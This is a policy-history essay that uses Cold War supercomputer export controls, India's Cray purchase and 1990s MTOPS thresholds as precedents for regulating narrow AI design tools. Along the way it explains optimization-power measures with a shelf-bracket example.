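# Supercomputer Export Controls and Weapons-Simulation Codes as Precedents for Controlling Narrow AI Design Tools

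## Simulators, optimizers and export controls

Export controls are laws that restrict what may leave a country and who abroad may receive it. Since the early Cold War, the United States and its allies have applied them to arms and to things that help people make arms, including fast computers. A fast computer lets an engineer calculate how an aircraft, a car or a warhead will behave before anyone builds it. To slow foreign weapons programs, governments therefore tried to keep these computers, and some of the software that runs on them, out of foreign laboratories. Newer software can also propose designs. Biological design tools, for example, are AI models that learn from biological data and predict or propose proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. Whether and how to restrict such software is an open question, and the old computer controls are the obvious precedent.

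### Licences, lists and users

An export licence is the government permission an exporter needs to send a listed item, program or piece of know-how to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues licences for most goods that are not weapons, under its *Export Administration Regulations* (2019 and other editions). Many of these goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. High-performance computers are a standard example because people use them for weather forecasts, climate models and simulated nuclear weapon tests, as McLoughlin and Fergusson explained to the US Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). Products used only or almost only by armed forces fall under separate munitions rules.

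Dual-use goods are awkward to regulate because most buyers are harmless but a few are dangerous. A ban would block the harmless buyers too and, as computer makers told Congress, hand the sales to foreign competitors, while free trade would let the dangerous ones buy freely. A licence requirement lets officials review each sale.

Most licence requirements start from a list. The American list describes items by their technical characteristics, and an exporter compares the product with the entries and then checks the destination. For computers, the characteristic that mattered was speed. The entry set a control threshold, the measured performance above which an export needs a licence, which regulators in the 1990s expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). List-based controls of this kind are practical because the exporter can apply them by looking at the product.

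An end-user control depends instead on who receives an item or what they will do with it, whatever its performance. *15 C.F.R. Part 742*, which contains list-based rules, leaves exports of unlisted items for certain nuclear, missile, or chemical and biological weapons uses to a separate part. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) sets out that part, which includes rules on microprocessors for military users and licence rules for the Entity List, a list of named foreign organisations and people. An ordinary office computer that no list entry describes can go to a school without a licence, but the same computer may need one if the exporter knows that it is going to a missile design bureau. An exporter in doubt can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security whether a given combination of use, user and destination requires a licence, though the reply does not bind the agency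 later.

End-user controls have a weakness that list-based controls lack, because they mostly regulate what happens after delivery. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), from a panel advising on American export policy, described how a foreign owner could take a product apart to copy it, move it to another site, or use manufacturing equipment to make weapon parts. The owner could also keep the product in place but change its use, which the subpanel called "diversion-in-place". Its example was a supercomputer in a weather research facility that runs military calculations. The subpanel suggested inspections without notice, software that runs only on certain machines, remote monitoring for calculations that did not fit the declared work, and a shut-off mechanism. It expected these measures to work best against relocation and advised against relying on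 them where violations would be hard to detect.

The subpanel also thought that commodities could not be controlled. Governments could keep track of each supercomputer of the time because the machines were large, few and dependent on the maker's engineers. Commodities were the opposite. The subpanel proposed eight criteria for identifying them, and a product that met six counted as a commodity. The criteria included worldwide production of at least a million units, a price under $25,000 and a size under one cubic metre. The subpanel argued that trying to control commodities wasted government resources and undermined the credibility of the controls that could work.

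### What goes into a design

Designing a steel shelf bracket on a computer takes four ingredients. The first is the computer, which does the arithmetic. The second is a program that turns the physics of bending metal into steps the computer can carry out. The third is measured data on how much stress the steel takes before it yields, and on how earlier brackets behaved on the test bench, so that the engineer can check the program against real metal. The fourth is a person who chooses the problem, including what counts as a good answer.

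A shortage of one ingredient can make the others nearly useless. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that simulating a nuclear explosion relies on codes and extensive data that come partly from real tests. Relatively few countries have tested, and those that have keep the data secret. The US House Select Committee that examined Chinese acquisitions of American technology in the late 1990s similarly judged that, to get the full benefit of fast computers, China would also have to obtain application software and weapon test data, integrate the systems, and run quality-controlled production. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) bases its case for controls partly on the premise that some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to use such machines, since controls achieve little where nobody has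 that ability.

Skill can make up for some lack of computing speed, though. The designers of the first atomic weapons worked with slide rules, and McLoughlin and Fergusson report that many experts thought commercially available computers were sufficient for designing a nuclear weapon. On that view, highly advanced computers matter for developing later, more sophisticated generations of weapons.

Simulators and optimizers divide the work between person and machine differently. A simulation code predicts how a design described by the user will behave. To test a bracket, for example, an engineer writes an input file describing its shape, its steel and the load on its arm. The code calculates the stresses and shows where the metal would fail, if anywhere. The engineer studies the result, changes the shape and runs the code again. The code does not rank one bracket above another or suggest the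 next shape to try; the engineer does both.

A narrow optimizer is a program that searches designs of one kind for those that best meet a design target, which is a property or score chosen by the user. It has no goals or plans beyond that search. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) illustrates the pattern with simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm that constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. After many rounds, it outputs a single choice. Demski calls this selection and contrasts it with control (a term unrelated to export controls here), as in a heat-seeking missile, which flies one path and cannot go back to try another.

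The feedback in such a loop often comes from a simulation code, so little separates simulators from optimizers in practice. An engineer with a bracket simulator can make it part of an optimizer by writing a short script that alters the input file, runs the code, keeps the better shape and repeats. The optimizer demands less of its user, because saying what a bracket should do takes less knowledge than proposing a promising design. Stating a target well still takes skill, though, and a search that relies on an inaccurate simulation will find brackets that perform well only in that simulation.

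Some writing on AI uses "optimizer" more broadly, which matters for what a control would guard against. Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, distinguishes a system that solves a computational optimization problem, such as a program that finds the cheapest shipping schedule, from a system that pushes its surroundings towards some state, as a person does. A system can be one without being the other, and he objects that some arguments about AI risk move between the two senses without explanation. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Skalse co-wrote, had already defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an explicitly represented objective. By that definition a bottle cap is not an optimizer, however well it keeps the water in. Some readers of Skalse's post replied that the two kinds are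 hard to separate, since every program runs on a physical machine and a strong enough search might find answers that act on the world. That possibility is remote for a bracket search, because its output is a shape in a file and nothing happens until a person makes the bracket.

### Counting a search in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on how much a search has achieved. Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, wanted a measure that would apply to any process that steers towards preferred outcomes, human minds and natural selection included. It takes a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the logarithm to base 2, with a minus sign to make the result positive:

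bits = −log2 (outcomes that score at least as well ÷ all possible outcomes)

An outcome in the top half scores at least 1 bit, and one in the top quarter scores at least 2. Each further bit means that the search has hit a target half as large. Twenty bits therefore corresponds to a target of about one in a million, the round figure Yudkowsky gives in *Optimization* (2008).

If the shape of the shelf bracket depends on twenty yes-or-no choices, such as whether to add a rib here or a hole there, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible shapes. A program simulates each one, records the load at which it breaks, and picks the shape that holds the most. If there are no ties, the winner is the only one of the 1,048,576 shapes that holds that much, so the search scores −log2(1 ÷ 1,048,576) = 20 bits.

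Now the user changes one line and asks for the shape that breaks under the smallest load. The program, the steel data and the simulations are the same as before. Again one shape out of 1,048,576 does as well as the winner, and again the search scores 20 bits. One of the two brackets holds up the shelf and the other drops it. (Nor is the second target always a malicious one. Road engineers want signposts that snap when a car hits them.)

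The table varies the ranking, the reference set (the outcomes that the count includes) and the shape that the search returns.

| Ranking | Reference set | Shape found | Shapes at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest first | 1,048,576 shapes | The strongest | 1 | 20 |
| Weakest first | 1,048,576 shapes | The weakest | 1 | 20 |
| Weakest first | 1,048,576 shapes | The strongest | 1,048,576 | 0 |
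| Strongest first | 2,097,152 shapes, the extra half all feeble | The strongest | 1 | 21 |
| Pass or fail; a quarter pass | 1,048,576 shapes | Any that passes | 262,144 | 2 |

The final number doesn't include the target, so someone who learns only that a search reached 20 bits cannot tell whether the bracket is safe. Yudkowsky argued more generally in *Optimization* that powerful optimization processes need not share a preference ordering, and that some would steer towards outcomes that are not good. The third row shows that the same strong bracket earns 20 bits under one ranking and none under its reverse.

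The reference set matters as much. Adding a million weak shapes that no engineer would consider raises the score by about one bit without improving the bracket. For a bracket with twenty switches, the set is at least explicit. Demski counts this as an advantage of selection, because the possibilities and the score are both given and anyone can compare the output with a random pick. Real design problems seldom come with such a list. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) replaces the plain count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if nobody had optimized. A reader of the post objected that choosing the default is practically the whole problem. Yudkowsky himself conceded that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems, and he offered it as an ideal for other measures to approximate.

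Because the measure counts only the order of the outcomes, it ignores the size of the differences between them. The best bracket scores 20 bits whether it holds ten times the load of the average one or a gram more. *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Oldenziel, 2023) looks for a measure that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another. It lists six natural requirements and proves that any measure meeting all six amounts to an average of the user's own scores, suitably rescaled. The kind of measure it prefers goes negative when things get worse, but "worse" is relative to the scores the user wrote down. A user who wants the shelf to fall will write scores that make its fall a gain, so no formula of this family can establish that the target is a bad one.

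The measure also ignores effort. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if the number of trials does not count, the best method is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky's own suggestion for measuring intelligence was to divide optimization power by the resources used. If one simulation takes a second, trying all 1,048,576 shapes takes about twelve days, while a computer a thousand times as fast needs under eighteen minutes. Both searches end at 20 bits. After one day, the slow machine would have tried 86,400 shapes in no particular order, and the best of them would typically score around 17 bits. In a blind search like this, doubling the speed adds about one bit in a fixed time until the shapes run out. A search that learns from its earlier trials may need far fewer of them, in which case the machine's speed is a poor guide to the result.

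A limit on computer speed can therefore remove a few bits of optimization from a search when the user has little time and an inefficient method. This applies to both the shelf-maker and the saboteur.

### Where a control could attach

Each ingredient gives regulators a different means of control. Computing power is measurable and, at least in a large machine, hard to hide, but it can be used for any purpose. A program is more specific than a machine but far easier to copy. Test data can be more specific still, and a government that produced them may be able to keep them secret. An exporter can check a user's identity at the time of sale, though diversion-in-place remains possible afterwards. The design target is the ingredient closest to the harm itself, but it is also the hardest to see from outside, because it may exist only as a line in a file that the user can rewrite between runs.

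*High-Performance Computing* (1994), a study by American and Russian authors, looked beyond controlling hardware alone and outlined three parallel tracks covering application domains, institutional arrangements, and technologies and controls. Governments have since tried several of these approaches, sometimes two or three at once, on computers, weapon codes and, more recently, AI models. The history of those attempts bears on whether a control should apply to computing power, programs, data, users or targets.

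## Cold War controls on supercomputers, and India's Cray

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods away from the Soviet bloc. Its members, who came to include Japan and most of NATO, met in Paris to negotiate lists of goods to withhold, but no treaty bound them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) compares CoCom with today's American controls on China and describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments reluctant to publicize their discrimination against Soviet trade.

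CoCom's early lists covered even typewriters (Galeev and Sastry, *The Cold War History of Export Controls*). Over the following decades its members narrowed the embargo to high technology, including computers. By the 1970s European firms had their own computers to sell in the East. According to the historian Frank Cain, whose *Computers and the Cold War* draws on British and American archives, the United States responded by letting Britain export its slower machines so that it would stay in CoCom, while keeping strict control over the faster ones.

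Officials separated slow computers from fast ones by their processing data rate, which measured in millions of bits per second how much data a machine could handle. A presidential directive, *U.S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*, raised the limit for easy licensing from 8 million bits per second to 32 million. The directive must date from before 1975, because one copy went to the Atomic Energy Commission, which closed that January. In July 1984 CoCom raised its ceiling to 48 million, according to *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*, a news report of the time.

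Mann (1985), in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, described the new rules in effect from January 1985. For machines rated between 5 and 15, each government could decide alone and report its sales monthly. Between 28 and 48, the other members had 30 days to review the sale and would view it favorably if the buyer seemed civilian. Above 48, all 15 members had to agree. The Defense Department called 48 a "red line". Commerce Department officials insisted that CoCom had rejected any such line, then conceded that one existed in practice. Members were not supposed to sell to a military user at any level.

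### Crays under guard

*U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) dates the dispute over supercomputer exports to the mid-1970s, when the American firm Cray Research began selling its machines. By the early 1980s Japanese companies could build supercomputers too, so a buyer refused an American machine might get a Japanese one instead. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments negotiated the Supercomputer Safeguard Plan, which covered sales to every country except the United States, Japan and Canada. The United States applied the plan through informal guidelines and case-by-case bargaining between the manufacturer and a group of agencies led by the Commerce Department. Japan ran a similar system, but American manufacturers complained that it was laxer and let Japanese companies sell in markets closed to American ones.

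The plan targeted diversion-in-place, such as weapons work on a weather computer. According to Arquilla's *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (1996), the manufacturer's technicians typically ran the computer in a separate building outside the buyer's control, and the buyer received only the results. When Washington and Tokyo renewed their arrangement in 1991, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* that security staff would watch the machine constantly, inspect programs and audit its past use. The rules would also limit who could use it and what kinds of program they could run.

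Johnston judges that this system was effective until the mid or late 1980s, because supercomputers were so bulky, rare and dependent on their makers that a country could hardly acquire or run one in secret. There were few enough of them for officials to know every site. In 1987 Reuters counted about 300 modern supercomputer installations worldwide, all in North America, Western Europe and Japan. The National Academies subpanel added that officials could identify each machine by its serial number and that the machines kept internal records of their users. The machines were also difficult to dispose of.

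### Three definitions in three years

Until 1988 no American statute defined a supercomputer. Manufacturers wanted a definition because the Defense Department could otherwise interfere when allies resold ordinary American desktops and mainframes to the Eastern bloc. Congress provided one in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, which set the threshold at 160 megaflops, or 160 million floating-point operations (such as additions or multiplications) per second.

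In 1990 the Commerce Department replaced the single threshold with three, at 100, 150 and 300 megaflops, and applied them according to the risk it saw in the buying country. The agreement with Japan followed in June 1991. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (1991) defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 MTOPS, a figure that can't be compared directly with the earlier thresholds because MTOPS are calculated with a different formula. For sales to countries of concern, such as those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two governments would require strict safeguards and consult each other before each export.

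None of these thresholds lasted long. The National Academies subpanel expected desktop machines to pass 100 megaflops during 1991, which would have raised the number of sites to police from a few hundred to tens of thousands. By 1993 the 195 MTOPS threshold covered workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers use, and later that year the Clinton administration raised it about tenfold.

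### What India asked for and what it got

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. Such a machine could turn satellite and ground measurements into a ten-day forecast in five hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (December 1986). Weaker computers took more than 150 hours, so the first six days of the forecast would have passed before it was finished.

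The same computer could help design nuclear weapons or break codes. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and bought most of its arms from the Soviet Union, so American officials worried that Indian weapon designers would use the machine and that the technology would reach Moscow. They proposed that Americans operate the computer and make surprise inspections. India objected that this infringed its sovereignty. Negotiators reached a tentative agreement at the end of 1986, after a year of deadlock, and observers believed that the United States had dropped both demands.

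The choice of model was just as contentious. India asked for the XMP-24, a Cray with two processors. Some American officials would have preferred to sell older technology, and N. Seshagiri, who headed computer development for the Indian government, replied that India would not pull a machine out of "the garbage pit". In March 1987, Ronald Reagan wrote to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that the safeguards were satisfactory and the sale could go ahead (National Security Archive, 1987). The United States offered a weaker machine than India had requested. Gandhi accepted it that October and wrote that he hoped for a quick upgrade "to fully meet our requirements" (also in the National Security Archive).

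India bought the single-processor XMP-14 for $20 million. Cray had previously sold that model only to Washington's Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A minister later told the Indian parliament that the government had signed the purchase contract on 5 May 1988, along with an agreement for Cray to maintain the hardware and system software (Rajya Sabha, *Written Answers to Questions*, 1988).

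The machine went to the national centre for medium-range weather forecasting in New Delhi, where American supervision continued despite whatever the negotiators conceded in 1986. Martin and Raghuram (1996) write in *Fray over Cray* that the computer remained under direct American security until 1994. A history of Indian satellite mapping published by Geospatial World describes a gatekeeper, appointed by the United States, who strictly monitored visitors and what the machine was processing. India's space agency, whose own computer needed 12 to 18 hours to process a single airborne radar image, gave up on using the Cray and looked at Indian machines.

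The monitoring also stopped the kind of work it was meant to stop. In May 1992 the Indian press complained that aeronautical engineers had been unable to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. According to Auerbach (1993), in the Washington Post article *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, Cray officials cited the episode as proof that the safeguards worked. The complaint is decent evidence for that, since it came from the people the safeguards had shut out. Blocking the aircraft work was also inconsistent with Reagan's 1987 letter, which had offered American technology for the same aircraft.

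India tried to buy a second Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Officials in the Bush administration argued for two years over how to prevent its use in nuclear and missile work, and in December 1992 India withdrew from the purchase. Cray had already built the $10 million machine. Most customers by then wanted something newer, so it sat in a Wisconsin factory, where the company used it to test spare parts.

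### PARAM and the argument from denial

By that time India had its own supercomputer, PARAM, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers and divided each problem among them. Auerbach reports that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray meant for Bangalore, and that PARAMs cost $350,000 and had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. Lisa Kjaer of Cray's Washington office concluded that the American government had "essentially created competition" for its own industry.

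The dates only partly support her. An account published by UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, dates the decision to build a supercomputer to 1987 and attributes it to delay in getting the Cray for weather forecasting and a firm belief that India could do the job itself. The government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which built PARAM, in August 1988, three months after it signed the contract for the Delhi Cray. So the failure of the Bangalore sale cannot have started the project. The slow negotiations of the mid-1980s probably hastened it, though nobody can say by how much.

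Denial did not have this effect everywhere. Arquilla put India's home-built capability in the mid-1990s at around three billion operations per second, against 1.5 billion for Russia and China, which had been under CoCom's embargo for decades. He thinks India's lead confirms that exclusion spurs domestic effort, but if exclusion were enough, Russia should have been ahead. The National Academies subpanel had found in 1991 that Soviet high-performance projects lacked suitable components and the factories to make them. India could use ordinary parts, and had to develop ways to connect and program them.

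PARAM's speed also needs some discounting. A machine with 256 small processors approaches its full speed only on problems that programmers can split into pieces that run at the same time, and Auerbach does not say where the factor of 28 comes from. Even by its makers' account, PARAM was far slower than the best Crays. The advanced military uses that Arquilla lists, such as designing new armour or detecting quiet submarines, require from about eight billion to more than 20 billion operations per second. When American rules loosened, Indian institutions bought American machines again, which they would have had less reason to do if a domestic machine had closed the gap. Digital Equipment Corporation shipped a supercomputer to the Bangalore institute in 1996, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998).

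Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a group that campaigned for strict controls, told Auerbach that India's need to build its own supercomputer vindicated the policy. He argued that someone's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell him an assault rifle. His point about speed is fair, but it leaves out supervision. A Cray in Bangalore might have come with inspectors and a log of every program, while India could use a PARAM in its nuclear programme, or sell one to anybody, without US permission. Which outcome was safer depends on how much a Cray's extra speed would have helped a weapon designer. The experts mentioned earlier who thought commercial machines were sufficient for designing a nuclear weapon would have expected it to help fairly little.

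Pakistan could not buy a Cray either, and it began a supercomputing programme in the mid to late 1980s. Little is recorded about what the programme achieved. The most damaging spread of nuclear technology from Pakistan, which controls on computers did nothing to stop, came through the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, whose network sold North Korea, Iran and Libya gas centrifuges for enriching uranium.

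### Whether CoCom worked

Galeev and Sastry, writing on the history of computing controls, say of CoCom that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". But Lind and Mastanduno argue that CoCom failed to keep important technology from the Soviet Union and that its control list kept growing, which weakened enforcement and tempted members to defect.

Controlled technology still reached the Soviet Union. During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions each year, and by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were collecting foreign technology. In the most notorious case, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet navy's suppliers advanced milling machines, which helped make submarine propellers quieter. Computers also got through, including VAX machines from Digital Equipment Corporation in 1983.

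Measuring how far the controls failed from such cases is harder. A CIA official told Congress in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western items the Soviets held, but that figure does not show how many other items the embargo kept out. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. But the department wanted tighter controls, and the official in charge of its export control effort had estimated in 1978 that the controls contributed to a lead of only two to five years.

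The evidence on the list's growth is mixed for computers. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington pressed its allies to restrict even personal computers, and the 1984 accord tightened the rules on software and larger minicomputers. But the same accord loosened the rules for mainframes, and the speed ceilings rose with each revision. Tech Monitor reported that the members halved their core list in 1991, after cutting it by a third the year before, which left about a third of the original. Lind and Mastanduno tie expansion to moments of high tension, and the cuts came as the Soviet threat was fading, so the evidence supports a weaker version of their account, in which the list grew and shrank with the members' fears.

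Both sides largely agree that the Soviet Union stayed behind because its factories could not absorb or spread the technology that its agents obtained. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck plant, military factories, the state tourism operator and the Olympic Committee bidding against one another for the same IBM computer. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much the embargo contributed. Lind and Mastanduno cite Philip Hanson's study of Soviet acquisitions, which found that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint, but they think Soviet inefficiency was perhaps the larger cause. Cappiello, in *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on computer controls, argues that the two worked together, because changes in Western controls produced changes in Soviet policy that widened the gap further than anyone had expected. If she is right, nobody can cleanly divide the lag between embargo and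 inefficiency, and the Soviet record is a poor guide to what the same controls would do to a country that uses imported technology well.

CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, keeps a common list of sensitive goods, but each government decides for itself whether to allow their export.

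## Setting a performance threshold in the 1990s

In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed on a threshold of 195 MTOPS, measured by a formula called composite theoretical performance (CTP). Exporters calculated a machine's CTP from the speed of its parts. American regulators used CTP until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with another measure.

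The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the same agency under its earlier name, sets out the calculation in three steps. The exporter first finds the calculating rate of each computing element, typically a processor's arithmetic unit, from the time it takes to do basic arithmetic. For a unit that handles only fixed-point numbers, such as integers, the rate is one divided by three times the duration of an addition in microseconds. The exporter then adjusts the rate for word length, the number of bits in each number the unit works on, since an operation on longer numbers counts for more. Finally, the exporter combines the processors' rates, counting each extra processor at less than its full rate because linked processors, like those in India's PARAM, rarely reach the sum of their speeds. The rule treats processors that share a memory differently from those that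 don't, and it leaves out parts that only run disks, displays or communications.

Suppose each processor in a machine can do 450 million additions a second, or 450 per microsecond. Dividing by three gives a rate of 150 MTOPS. If the processor uses 32-bit words, and these earn two-thirds of full credit, it scores 100. Now put four of them in one machine with a shared memory, and let each processor after the first count for three-quarters. (Both weights are for illustration.)

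CTP = 100 + 3 × (0.75 × 100) = 325 MTOPS

On these figures, a machine with three processors scores 250 MTOPS and would have counted as a supercomputer under the 1991 agreement. A machine would need 20 processors to reach 1,500 MTOPS and 27 to reach 2,000.

CTP is a theoretical speed. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programmes for Congress, pointed out in *Export Controls* (1998) that a higher CTP means more raw performance but does not show how fast a machine will run a given program. Two computers with the same CTP can run at very different speeds on a problem whose parts must constantly exchange data.

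### 1,500 or 2,000?

Accounts disagree about the number the Clinton administration chose when it first changed the threshold. In September 1993 the administration announced that it would define a supercomputer as a machine of 2,000 MTOPS or more. According to a press report of the time, *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, industry lobbyists had sought exactly this level in six weeks of meetings with officials.

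The regulation that followed, on 24 February 1994, raised the threshold from 195 to 1,500. The Bureau of Export Administration explained that the United States had agreed on 1,500 with Japan, its partner in the supercomputer arrangement, and was still seeking 2,000. The legal definition stayed at 1,500 until January 1996.

Under the same rule, lower thresholds applied to some countries. A company could ship machines of up to 1,000 MTOPS to many countries without an individual licence, but only up to 500 MTOPS if the country was on a list drawn up for nuclear non-proliferation. For Iran and Syria, the licence requirement began at 6 MTOPS.

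### A floor and a ceiling

The US government had so far set the threshold by bargaining with industry and Japan. In an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), experts had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them instead. In early 1995, an interagency group chaired by the National Security Council ordered a study in time for new talks with Japan. The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored the work at Stanford University. In the resulting report, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) set out to make the choice of a threshold more factual and repeatable.

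They began with three premises behind any control on fast computers:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need such computers, and people without them can solve these problems badly or not at all.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to pursue these or similar problems.
3. The computers have features that make effective control possible.

If either of the first two fails, the policy has no justification, and if the third fails, nobody can carry it out. Goodman and his co-authors thought a strong case could be made for all three during the Cold War.

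The third premise sets a floor for the threshold, because governments and manufacturers lack the resources to keep track of computers below some level of performance. The authors estimated that level from the machines' power, size and ease of upgrading, the number sold, and the variety of makers and sales channels. They allowed up to two years after a model's launch for its market to mature, partly because, according to GAO's summary, customers replace their machines after about two years and the original seller may no longer know where the old ones go. Like the National Academies subpanel on commodities, the authors warned that controls below the floor would lose credibility. They also warned that such controls would burden the computer industry.

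The first premise sets a ceiling on the threshold, which is the performance needed by the least demanding military applications above the floor. A higher threshold would remove controls on the machines that those applications need. The study covered nuclear weapons, code-breaking, the design of advanced conventional weapons and the conduct of military operations. One group of research and development applications started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational applications started at about 10,000. The operational group included battlefield surveillance, defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, and weather forecasts precise enough for military use.

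A government could then set the threshold anywhere between the two. The authors suggested a point near one or the other, depending on how cautious the government wanted to be. The table compares their estimates.

| Date | Floor (limit of control) | Nearest group of applications above it | Room for a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 MTOPS | About 7,000 | About 5,000 to 7,000 |
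| Late 1996 or 1997 | About 7,500 | About 10,000 | About 7,500 to 10,000 |
| Before 2000 | More than 16,000 | Neither group | None, unless other applications justify it |

The floor was rising much faster than the needs of any particular application. Once it passed the needs of a group of applications, the controls could never again restrict that group, and the case for a threshold then rested on applications that needed more performance. Goodman and colleagues therefore wanted both limits recalculated at least once a year. They observed that, in practice, governments put off reviews until industry had applied a great deal of pressure.

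They also questioned how much a correct threshold would achieve. They conjectured that most national security applications were already possible on computers whose export nobody could control, or would be before the end of the decade. Some important applications depended less on processing power than on communication between computers, which CTP did not measure. They gave minimal attention to networks of ordinary computers and called for a separate study of them.

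### The four tiers of 1996

President Clinton announced a new policy on 6 October 1995, and it took effect in January 1996. In the preamble to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), officials based the policy on two findings: computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available on open markets within two years, and machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more had a significant number of strategic uses. Both figures closely follow the Stanford study, though Goodman and colleagues had forecast 7,500 rather than 7,000. The first group of applications therefore sits right at the government's limit of control but below the study's.

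The rule dropped the word "supercomputer" and sorted every country into one of four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (28 countries) | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None at any speed |
| 2 (106 countries) | Latin America, South Korea, Poland, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 (50 countries) | China, India, Pakistan, Russia, the Middle East | Above 2,000 for military or weapons-proliferation users and uses; above 7,000 for everyone |
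| 4 (7 countries) | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Virtual embargo |

The third tier combined a list-based control above 7,000 MTOPS with an end-user control between 2,000 and 7,000. In the rule's own example, an exporter could ship a 5,000 MTOPS graphics workstation to a civilian user in India without seeking permission. Less than ten years earlier, heads of government had negotiated over India's request for a machine to forecast the monsoon.

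The 2,000 MTOPS threshold fits badly with the 1995 study by Goodman and colleagues, which considered machines below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the figure, or produce documents that explained it. The threshold makes more sense as an end-user control, since an American company can refuse to sell to a missile laboratory even if the laboratory could get a similar machine elsewhere. But the company has to recognise the buyer as a missile laboratory, and some industry and government officials told GAO that exporters lacked the information to tell military buyers from civilian ones in some tier 3 countries, particularly China.

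The number of computer licences approved by the Commerce Department fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in fiscal year 1997, while exports of the faster machines rose from about 300 to more than 3,300. The first export figure counts machines above 1,500 MTOPS and the second those of at least 2,000, so the true increase was larger. Almost three-quarters of the machines exported between January 1996 and September 1997 went to tier 1. China received 77 and India 19, all without individual licences.

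The government had also reduced its supervision of computers after delivery. It could still attach safeguards to a licence, but Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed the computers' logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring, which they regarded as the exporter's responsibility. They did send inspectors to check that machines had arrived, but GAO noted that these visits could not detect a change of use, only relocation. The inspectors also had no computer-specific training. William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, replied that visits revealed much more than a machine's location and that about 55 of his staff were about to be trained. Congress tightened the rules for the third tier after American computers were found in Russian weapons laboratories. From early 1998, exporters had to notify the government of every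 planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials had ten days to object.

### Testing the premises again

In April 1998 Goodman and Wolcott, now with Patrick Homer, published the follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that hardware controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Military applications were plentiful, but it had become hard to find any that strongly met all three tests: extremely important, likely to be pursued effectively by a country of concern, and severely held back without a computer that governments could still control.

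This result is more damaging than finding that the threshold needs raising. Each premise could be true of some application without any single application satisfying them all. Designing a simple weapon, for instance, may be important and within a country's ability but require only a desktop computer. A calculation that needs the fastest computers may interest only countries that already have them.

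The follow-up also proposed that officials rate a computer by the highest performance it could reach, not its performance at export. Manufacturers were selling machines that customers could expand by adding processor boards without the seller's help or knowledge. In the example above, a company could export the four-processor machine at 325 MTOPS, and the buyer could later expand it to twenty processors and 1,525 MTOPS. Under the proposal, the machine would be rated at 1,525 from the start. GAO recommended that the government consider the idea and added the option of physically altering machines for tier 3 countries so that nobody could upgrade them past the limit. When GAO asked, agencies offered no evidence that countries of concern had upgraded American machines in violation of the rules.

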